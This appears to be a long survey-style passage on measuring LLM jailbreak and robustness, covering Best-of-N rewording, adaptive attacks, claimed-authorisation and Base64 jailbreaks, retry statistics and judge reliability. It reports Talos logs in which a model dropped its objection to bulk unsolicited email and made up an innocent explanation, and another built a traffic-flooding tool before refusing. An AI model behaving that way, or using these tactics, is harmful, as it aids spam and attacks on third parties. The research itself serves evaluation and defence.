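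Checking answers in isolation proved to be a weakness because an attacker can make an answer seem harmless out of context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Some of the screening classifiers are linear probes, which apply a simple formula to the protected model's internal states.

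The complete system uses one-fortieth of the computing that the team's first conversation-reading classifier used, though this comparison doesn't show how much computing it adds to running a model with no classifier. It refuses 0.05% of real traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, but no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is a demanding standard for the attacker, and some attacks may still have obtained useful answers to one or two questions.

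### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the success rates above come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. A real attacker can study a defence and change the attack to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken some advanced defences within hours of release.

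The In-Context Defense, which places refusals in the prompt, looked far more effective against an attack developed on other models than against one developed on the defended model. With two refusals in the prompt, a machine-generated string developed on other models worked on Vicuna 4% of the time, compared with 60% without the defence. When Wei and colleagues ran the search on Vicuna itself with the refusals in place, the resulting string worked 75% of the time, compared with 95% without the defence. Part of the gap between 4% and 75% comes from the attacker's access to the model, which also raised the success rate when there was no defence.

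Zhang and colleagues tested their detector similarly, by altering prompts to lower its harmfulness score while keeping the attack effective. At the strongest setting, the text attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 24.4% to 45.2%, not far below the 53.1% with no defence. A more robust version of the detector reduced the rate to 39.2%.

The simplest way to adapt many-shot jailbreaking is to add more demonstrations, so a test at one fixed length is weak evidence of how a defence would hold up against a determined attacker. Attackers can also change the demonstrations to suit the defence. Ackerman and Panickssery allowed for this by giving their attacker substitute markers, and Peng and colleagues added text to each demonstration telling the classifier that it was safe. The 2% success rate against warning text comes from the standard attack, and an attacker who knew about the warning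 might do much better. Human testers adjust to a defence as they work, so the 1,700 hours they spent on Anthropic's classifiers are better evidence than a fixed list of prompts, although Perez and Sharma give no separate figure for attacks by demonstration.

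## Rewording, repeated attempts and how success is measured

Attackers can also change a model's answers without demonstrations, by rewording an instruction or sending many versions of one request. A single success rate is then harder to interpret, because it depends on how many times the attacker tries, the resources each try takes, and who decides whether an answer was harmful.

### Edits to the instruction

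Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust* (first released as PromptBench), edited only the instruction, such as the sentence that tells a model to classify a review. They left the questions alone. One instruction often serves many questions, so a single bad edit can spoil all the answers. Their attack looks for an edit δ to the instruction P that does the most damage over a whole dataset:

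maximise Σ loss(P + δ, x; y)

The sum runs over the questions x and their correct answers y, and the loss is higher when the model does worse. The researchers adapted seven existing methods to edit the instructions. These methods add typos, swap words for near-synonyms, append irrelevant sentences or random strings, or use instructions written in another language and translated into English. In a survey, at least 85% of people found the edited instructions acceptable.

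Tasks such as translation and arithmetic use different scores, so the researchers measured the relative loss:

performance drop rate = 1 − (score with edited instruction / score with original instruction)

A fall from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 25%. If an edit happens to improve the score, the rate is negative. These are the averages over 13 datasets:

| Edit to the instruction | Average drop |
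|---|---|
| Typos (two methods) | 21% and 17% |
| Substitute words (two methods) | 31% and 33% |
| Random string added | 12% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 11% |
| Phrasing translated from another language | 22% |

The paper's introduction gives 39% for substitute words, which does not match its table. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages or larger, so the effect of any one edit was hard to predict.

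Score losses varied more between models than between edits. Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its score on average and Llama 2 13B lost 51%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is probably too low, because searching for edits against GPT-4 would have cost too much and Zhu and colleagues instead reused the ones they had found for ChatGPT. Among the other models, edits found for one carried over poorly to another.

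Adding three correct demonstrations to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. The demonstrations presumably show the model what the task is even when the instruction is garbled.

Drop rates are hard to compare across tasks. A model that falls from 90% accuracy to guessing has a drop rate of 44% if there are two possible answers, but 72% if there are four. The measure also counts every wrong answer equally, whether or not an attacker would have wanted it.

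### What real attackers typed

Criminals appear to use much simpler wording than these search programs produce. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, published an analysis of logs from attackers who used AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

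Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model complied. Others described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some split a project across several sessions so that no single request looked dangerous. One group replaced malicious verbs with neutral ones, but Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

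In one case, a man was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with his company and called the plan close to phishing. When he replied that they were his own former users, the model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why the files carried the names of other companies. In another case, a model refused to keep improving a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had built a working version.

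These logs show which methods can work, but not how often, because they come only from attackers who carelessly exposed them and Talos doesn't report how many attempts were made or refused. In a controlled test, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but 99.6% of attacks succeeded when the prompt gave the user a made-up identity with special authorisation.

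Users' claims that they have permission are hard to defend against because they are often true. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models have to support people who look for security flaws for a living. An honest tester and a criminal can type the same sentence, just as an honest user and an attacker can write the same reversed labels.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

An attacker whose request fails can try again with slightly different wording. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) automates this with a program that shuffles letters within words, changes capitals at random and alters an occasional character, while keeping the request readable. The program sends the altered request to the model and repeats with a new random version until GPT-4o judges an answer harmful or it has made N tries. It doesn't need the model's weights or probabilities, and it doesn't use the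 results of earlier tries to choose the next version.

The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, up to 10,000 tries each, and checked the flagged answers by hand. These are the shares of requests that succeeded at least once, with the cost the researchers calculated for a full run, including the judge:

| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Cost at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
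| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

When the researchers sent each request once and unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. Judged by this test alone, both models would seem almost perfectly safe. The researchers switched off Google's optional filter for the Gemini models. All six models tested are now old.

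Both the rewording and the repetition contribute to the attack's success. With 500 tries, random rewordings succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as sending the original text 500 times, depending on the model. But when Hughes and colleagues sent the successful versions again with the usual random sampling, those versions produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. The researchers also found no pattern connecting particular alterations with particular requests. The attack seems to work mainly because it gives the model many different chances to produce a harmful answer.

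Best-of-N also combines well with demonstrations. By itself, a prompt with 100 harmful demonstrations succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the same kind of prompt to Best-of-N cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to fewer than 300.

For most models, the success rate (ASR) roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are fitted constants. This resembles the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, but N here counts separate prompts, not demonstrations within one prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits it closely. In the table above, −log(ASR) falls by a factor of 1.9 between 100 and 1,000 tries, and by 1.9 again between 1,000 and 10,000. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the success rates of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

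### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose one try at a particular request succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, this gives a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 tries and 99.996% after 1,000. For a single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that every individual request in the Best-of-N data followed the exponential curve, even though the average over all requests looked like a power law.

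This is because some requests are much harder than others. Two sets of requests can have the same average p, the chance of success on one try. In the first set, p is 0.0505 for every request. In the second, p is 0.1 for half of the requests and 0.001 for the other half.

| Tries | All at 0.0505 | Half at 0.1, half at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

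After 100 tries, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of the easy half of the mixed set but on less than 10% of the hard half. From then on, the curve depends almost entirely on the hard requests. A developer therefore can't predict how well a model will resist a persistent attacker from the success rate for one try, or even from the average p.

Requests in real sets differ in p, the chance that a single try succeeds. After N tries, the attacker has usually succeeded on requests with p well above 1/N and failed on those with p well below it, so the share of failures is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be exactly 1/(N + 1), which is very nearly a power law with an exponent of 1. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests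 near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law in the Best-of-N experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of requests that were very hard to break on that model, since the attack succeeded on every request within the limit on tries.

The formula assumes that nothing changes between tries. If a provider suspends accounts after repeated refusals, the success rates above would overstate the danger from a single account.

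### Does the power law hold?

Researchers disagree about whether the exponent is really constant. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

ASR ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

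where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The failure rate is then a power law with a fixed exponent, α. An evaluator could estimate α from a modest number of tries and calculate the risk from a much larger number.

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli argued that no such fixed exponent exists. Biroli attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion weights with up to 400 AdvBench requests, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. For most models, the logarithm of p roughly followed a bell curve across requests. A bell curve implies fewer extremely hard requests than the Beta distribution does, so the failure rate falls faster and faster. On Qwen2.5-3B, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

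Biroli also explains a sharper break that appears at very large N. Any test set has a hardest request, with some lowest probability p_min. Once N is well beyond 1/p_min, the attack has succeeded on nearly everything else, and for a set of R requests

average failure rate ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / R

This is the exponential curve of a single request, and the mixed set above behaves similarly. Once its easy half is gone, the failure rate is 0.5 × 0.999^N, and a researcher who measured the exponent at N tries would get about N/1,000. The exponent would be constant in a true power law, but here it rises from 0.1 at 100 tries to 1 at 1,000 and 10 at 10,000.

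Biroli drew random subsets of the requests to check whether the break came from the size of the test set. The break came later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test set caused it. The apparent change in the model's behaviour is therefore probably due to the test set running out of hard requests.

The bell-curve model also made better predictions. Biroli fitted it to at most 100 rewordings per request and used it to predict failure rates for up to 10,000. The tests covered two Qwen models and three ways of judging harm. The model's errors were 0.02 to 0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, against 0.10 to 0.29 for the Beta distribution and 0.15 to 1.30 for a simple power law. An error of 0.09 means a prediction was off by a factor of about 1.2, and an error of 1.30 means it was off by a factor of 20.

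The older data fit this argument in part. On GPT-4o-mini, −log(ASR) fell by a factor of 2.8 between 100 and 1,000 tries and by 3.1 between 1,000 and 10,000, so the exponent was rising. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar bend for GPT-4o, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. They attribute part of this to their statistical method, which treated any request that had not yet succeeded as impossible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no bend up to 10,000 tries. A power law may approximate the data well enough over one or two factors of ten, but it is a poor way to predict the effect of a million tries. Nobody has tested the bell-curve model on leading commercial models.

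Developers may face a trade-off. Biroli points out that, for the same average resistance, a model whose resistance varies widely between requests does better against a very persistent attacker and worse against a casual one. Whether this is acceptable depends on which requests the model resists most. In the mixed set, for example, it would matter a great deal whether the half at 0.001 were requests for insults or for nerve agents.

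### What an attack costs

Counting tries treats every try as equally expensive. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with W weights on L tokens takes about

2 · W · L operations

so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. Attacks that use gradients, or a second model to write the prompts, need more. The researchers plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent so far, and read off the computation at which the share reaches 50%.

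Each attack could take up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests. The table compares an attack that needs little computation, which puts the request into ready-made templates, with one that needs much more, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens. Computation is measured in trillions of operations.

| Model | Template: success | Template: computation to 50% | Gradient: success | Gradient: computation to 50% |
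|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

On the smallest model, the two attacks have the same success rate, but the gradient search uses more than twice as much computation. On the largest, it uses nearly 18 times as much and succeeds less often. An attacker who can use templates has little reason to use gradient search. Some of the increase down each column comes from larger models taking more computation to run, not from better resistance.

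Computation to 50% cannot be used to compare attacks that never reach 50%, because it is infinite for all of them. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model, neither the gradient search nor an attack that has another model rewrite the request reached 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also report average efficiency, the risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. The rewriting attack was seven times as efficient as the gradient search by that measure.

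Their results also show why one attack is not enough to judge a defence. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the success rate of the rewriting attack fell from 98% to 75%, but that of the gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest that the training covered only natural-sounding attacks.

Operations are a good common unit for researchers who run models themselves, but someone attacking a commercial model pays the provider's price. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures robustness in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful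 requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks.

Finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

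These prices assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a jailbreak may be possible for less than $14,000. The gap between the models is more informative than any single price, because all four faced the same attacks.

The Best-of-N costs are for a single request. A rewording found this way works only on that request, and not reliably even there, so the attacker has to pay again for the next one. A universal jailbreak costs almost nothing to reuse, and if it spreads, other attackers don't have to pay to find it. Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It needed no changes, took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded every time. The invented authorisation took 45 minutes. A third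 attack, in which the attacker wrote the opening of the model's reply, took 150 minutes and needed more control over the prompt. For attacks this cheap, the attacker's time and access matter more than the price of computation.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

All of these measures except computation alone depend on a judge, and different judges can rank the same models in different orders. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models and scored the responses with two judges. The rule-based judge counted an attack as successful unless the response was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. The content judge, the language model Phi-4, labelled each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

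| Model | Rule-based judge | Content judge: harmful or partly harmful | Content judge: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable model by the first measure, the second safest by the next, and the safest by the last. Phi-4 goes from safest to second most vulnerable. The final column is based on very few responses, seven for Phi-4 and one for Llama-3.1-8B, so only Mistral clearly differs from the other models there.

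Much of the change for Llama-3.1-8B comes from punctuation. The rule-based judge looked for refusals written with straight apostrophes, but Llama often used curly ones, so the judge counted those refusals as successes. At least 49 of Llama's 102 supposed successes were refusals of this kind, and removing them would lower its success rate from 40.8% to about 21%. The judge also counted as successes many responses in which a model had failed to decode a disguised request and produced nonsense.

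The content judge's ratings are also uncertain. The judge saw only the first 500 characters of each response, and Phi-4 graded its own answers. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked the ratings against reliable human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. Most of the responses counted as successes were only partly harmful. For disguised requests, the most successful type of attack, the judge rated 62.3% of responses partly or fully harmful, but only 7.1% fully harmful.

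Two purpose-built judges differed just as much in Biroli's experiments. Of the same responses, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. A person then read 500 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The same person found 3% of the responses that both judges had passed harmful. Since the judges passed the great majority of responses, they may have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

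Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in N tries is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The retry formula also applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless answers as harmful, then after 1,000 tries per request it will report a false success for 63% of the requests that got only harmless answers, and after 10,000 tries for nearly all of them.

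Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring short answers and answers that only repeated the request, then reading every flagged answer themselves. Hand-checking removes false successes but leads to a smaller undercount of the requests that can be broken. The program stops at the first flagged answer, so a false alarm ends the attack on that request. The researchers then count the request as unbroken, although more tries might have succeeded. They think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten out at large N.

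### Comparing the measures

The measures can give very different impressions of the same change. Take the earlier example, in which extra demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and suppose that each try costs one cent:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Expected successes in 100 tries | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
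| Chance of success after 10,000 tries | 1% | 63% |
| Average cost of one success | $10,000 | $100 |

Negative log-likelihood shows the change without sampling or a judge, so it suits developers who want an early warning about their own models. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and Kim and colleagues found that it can fall without the model becoming much more likely to comply.

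Success after N tries is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience, but judge errors and the choice of test requests affect it more than they affect the other measures. A paper that reports it should give the whole curve, since the ranking of two models can reverse between 10 tries and 1,000. Cost lets an evaluator compare attacks that have nothing else in common, but it goes out of date when prices fall or somebody publishes a better attack.

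None of these replaces the measures for wrong answers. Measuring the drop in accuracy is enough when any mistake is a problem, as with typos in an instruction, but it may not reveal a backdoor like those in the *DecodingTrust* experiments. Detecting a backdoor also requires measuring the attack success rate, which the evaluator can do only if they know the trigger.

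## How adversarial prompts differ from unfamiliar inputs

Language models also fail on inputs that nobody designed to mislead them. A classifier that judges ordinary film reviews well may do worse when the same opinions are written in the style of the Bible. Researchers often group such out-of-distribution failures with deliberate attacks under "robustness", but good performance on one can be weak evidence of good performance on the other.

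### Average error and worst-case error

To measure how a model copes with unfamiliar inputs, an evaluator chooses a new source of data, Q, and calculates the average error on it:

error on unfamiliar inputs = E_Q [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here f is the model, x is an input and y is the right answer. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E_Q averages over examples from Q. The evaluator fixes Q in advance, without looking for the model's weak points.

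For an attack, the evaluator starts with ordinary data, P, and gives an opponent a set A(x) of allowed changes to each input. The opponent picks the most damaging one:

adversarial error = E_P [ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

The threat model determines what A(x) contains. For example, A(x) might contain every version of a question with up to three typos, or the same question preceded by any set of eight demonstrations.

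Suppose each of 1,000 reviews is worded in 20 ways that mean the same thing. Model A misclassifies exactly one version of every review. Model B misclassifies all 20 versions of 100 reviews and gets everything else right.

| Model | Average error over all versions | Error when an opponent picks the version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 10% |

Model A is the better choice if nobody is trying to fool it, but it is useless against an opponent who can find the version of a review that fools it. Finding that version takes no skill, since by the retry formula, 45 random tries give a 90% chance of hitting it for a given review.

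*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness slightly differently:

robustness = 1 − max over attacks a of Risk(a, f)

If the risk is an average over inputs, the opponent must use one attack for all of them. Suppose the 20 versions come from 20 rewriting rules, and each rule causes model A to err on a different twentieth of the reviews. Each rule alone succeeds only 5% of the time, although choosing a rule for each review would succeed every time. The same work distinguishes robustness from stability, which is how little the model's output probabilities change when the input changes slightly. Model B's answers are perfectly stable, but some of them are wrong.

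A worst case over a set of distributions, 𝒬, connects the two kinds of error:

worst case over distributions = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

If 𝒬 contains a single distribution, this is the error on unfamiliar inputs. If 𝒬 contains every distribution that an opponent could produce by changing inputs within A(x), this equals the adversarial error, because the most damaging distribution replaces every input with its worst version. An evaluator can also choose a set in between, such as every distribution within a distance η of the training data. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a limit of this kind in its definition of out-of-distribution robustness.

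Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats small perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks as three separate problems. One proposal for distribution shifts is to train a model to minimise a quantile of its error across domains, such as different hospitals or cameras. With the quantile at 0.9, training lowers the error that the model stays below in about nine out of ten domains. This is sensible when new domains turn up by chance, but an attacker who could choose the domain would pick one from the remaining tenth, where the error is higher.

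### Film reviews in the style of the Bible

In the same 2023 study that tested triggers, Wang and colleagues measured how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 coped with unfamiliar inputs. They took 872 film-review sentences from SST-2 and altered them in ways meant to leave the opinion unchanged. Some alterations affected only words, by adding typos and extra spaces or substituting Shakespearean words such as "doth". For others, a paraphrasing program rewrote whole sentences as tweets or in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. The prompts contained no demonstrations. These are the accuracies, with the stronger of two levels of paraphrasing:

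| Version of the reviews | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Typos and extra spaces | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| Shakespearean words | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Tweets | 81.0% | 90.6% |
| Romantic poetry | 69.3% | 85.8% |
| Shakespearean sentences | 64.6% | 83.1% |
| Biblical sentences | 63.1% | 83.1% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on every version. Biblical style lowered its accuracy by about 11 points, compared with nearly 26 for GPT-3.5. Over all ten altered sets, including the milder paraphrases, GPT-3.5 averaged 75.0% and GPT-4 87.9%. An adversary who could choose a style for each review would cause at least as many errors as the worst single style, so the adversarial error rate would be at least 36.9% for GPT-3.5 and 16.9% for GPT-4.

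Random typos lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.6 points, but edits found by a search did far more harm. In another part of the study, the researchers used TextBugger, a program that makes small spelling changes and word substitutions, to find edits that worked against Stable Vicuna, an open model. GPT-4 classified only 56.1% of the edited SST-2 sentences correctly and GPT-3.5 only 42.2%, although the program had not targeted either model.

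Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the two models trained on. The data very probably included Shakespeare and the Bible, so the unfamiliar part may be the combination of an old style with opinions about films. The paraphrasing may also have blurred some opinions, which would explain part of the loss. Both models received the same sentences, so the comparison between them is still fair.

### Questions about events after training

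When a model lacks the facts to answer a question, the best response is often to decline. Wang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about the news. They used 855 questions from 2020 and 263 from early 2023, which was after the period that the models' training data mainly covered.

| Questions | Model | Declined | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
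| 2020 | GPT-3.5 | 15.9% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| | GPT-4 | 14.7% | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 35.7% | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| | GPT-4 | 72.6% | 20.2% | 73.6% |

The last three columns are related by

right, of all questions = (1 − declined) × right, of those answered

If refusals count as errors, GPT-4 appears much worse than GPT-3.5 on the 2023 questions, but it declined about twice as often. When it answered, it was right slightly more often than GPT-3.5, though it answered only 72 questions. When the researchers added "I don't know" as an option, GPT-4 declined 89% of the 2023 questions. It also declined 37% of the 2020 questions, and its overall accuracy on those fell by nearly 17 points.

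Declining to answer helps less against an attack such as a trigger word, because the attacked question may be one the model can normally answer with confidence.

### Demonstrations from another style or subject

Demonstrations can be a poor match for the question even when no one has tampered with them. Wang and colleagues gave the models eight demonstrations before each restyled review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on reviews in a biblical style rose from 63.1% to 65.0% with ordinary reviews as demonstrations, and to 71.3% with biblical ones. GPT-4 gained less, reaching 83.2% with ordinary demonstrations and 84.6% with biblical ones. Demonstrations in the wrong style therefore still helped, but less than matching ones.

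Demonstrations on the wrong subject could lower accuracy. On questions about 2020 news, GPT-3.5 scored 73.5% with no demonstrations and 63.6% after five questions on machine learning. Its accuracy fell slightly even after questions from the same news quiz. GPT-4 dropped only to 74.7% after the machine learning questions, and rose to 84.4% after news questions and 85.1% after questions on general facts.

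GPT-4 improved mostly because it declined fewer questions. With demonstrations about general facts, it declined 3.5% of questions instead of 14.7%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 90.8% to 88.2%. With the news demonstrations, GPT-3.5 also nearly stopped declining, but it got no more questions right, so it was in effect giving wrong answers instead of refusing.

### GPT-4's opposite results

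GPT-4 handled unfamiliar styles better than GPT-3.5 but was easier to steer with triggers. When the test reviews were written in biblical style and the prompt gave the style no special meaning, GPT-4 lost less accuracy than GPT-3.5. When the demonstrations paired biblical style with the label "positive", GPT-4 followed that pattern more often. A better ability to separate style from opinion could explain both results, since it would let GPT-4 ignore the style in the first case and use it as a signal in the second.

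Comparing two models is not enough to show that this is a general trade-off. If the two kinds of robustness were unrelated, any two models would rank in opposite orders on them about half the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differed in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause. GPT-4 was not weaker against every attack, either. Averaged over six datasets, edits crafted against Stable Vicuna succeeded 35.5% of the time on GPT-4 and 39.8% on GPT-3.5.

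A much larger comparison is evidence against a trade-off, at least for edited text. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 models on adversarially edited sentences and, separately, on the restyled reviews from *DecodingTrust*. The two scores had a correlation of 0.75, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. General skill with language probably helps with both.

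Among the 20 models with the best overall results, scores for resisting jailbreaks varied much more than scores for handling unfamiliar styles. Jailbreak scores ranged from 47.4 to 99.5, while style scores ranged from 82.4 to 91.6. Grok 3 scored 89.6 on styles and 47.4 on jailbreaks, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.5 and 99.5. An evaluator could not have predicted that difference in jailbreak resistance from the two models' style scores alone. None of these tests put trigger words in demonstrations, so it remains unknown whether GPT-4's combination of strengths and weaknesses is common.

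### Jailbreaks that exploit unfamiliar formats

Some attacks work because they are unfamiliar. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails, one of which they call mismatched generalisation. Developers first train a model on a vast range of text, then use a much narrower set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it in that format.

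One example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A harmful request in Base64 is out-of-distribution for the safety training but not for the earlier, broader training. With reviews in biblical style, by contrast, the model became worse at the task itself. A jailbreak that uses a new format succeeds only if the model can still do the task in that format but no longer refuses.

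Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests and labelled the responses by hand. When both the request and the reply were encoded, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. GPT-3.5, a less capable model than GPT-4, answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

The other failure, competing objectives, does not require an unfamiliar format. Developers train models to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, the attacker might add rules that forbid the usual phrases of a refusal. With rules of this kind, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the rules but kept the layout, it answered none, so the unusual layout alone cannot explain the result.

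The strongest attacks combined both methods. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 84% of those to Claude v1.3. Choosing the most effective of 28 attacks for each request raised both figures to 100%, which shows how much success rates can depend on whether the attack is fixed or chosen for each request.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger fixes neither problem. A larger model understands more formats, so safety training has more to cover, and competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do. But they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes their account as a prominent hypothesis and tries to refine it by examining which areas of language each stage of training covers.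 *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it by proposing that attacks a model resists individually may succeed when combined, because the combination differs more from anything in the safety training.

### The same attack under a different system prompt

An attack and an innocent change of setting can also occur together. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests under the default setting, then sent the same text with only the system prompt changed. Each new system prompt described one of five personality traits, such as conscientiousness, and had nothing to do with safety. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request in every setting.

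The system prompt sometimes greatly changed an attack's success rate. A conscientious persona raised one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from the default 2% to 58%. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona raised the success rate. Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. In one test with a default rate of 14%, a philosophy tutor prompt raised the success rate by 50 percentage points and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

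No trait was consistently safe or dangerous. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious persona raised the success rate by 56 points for one attack, four for a second and zero for a third. The effect also depended on how the trait was described. On Llama 2 13B, the original description of agreeableness lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, but the rate averaged 18.4% across ten paraphrases of it.

Park and colleagues summarise a model's sensitivity to its setting with an indicator:

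SSI = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of the success rate across settings

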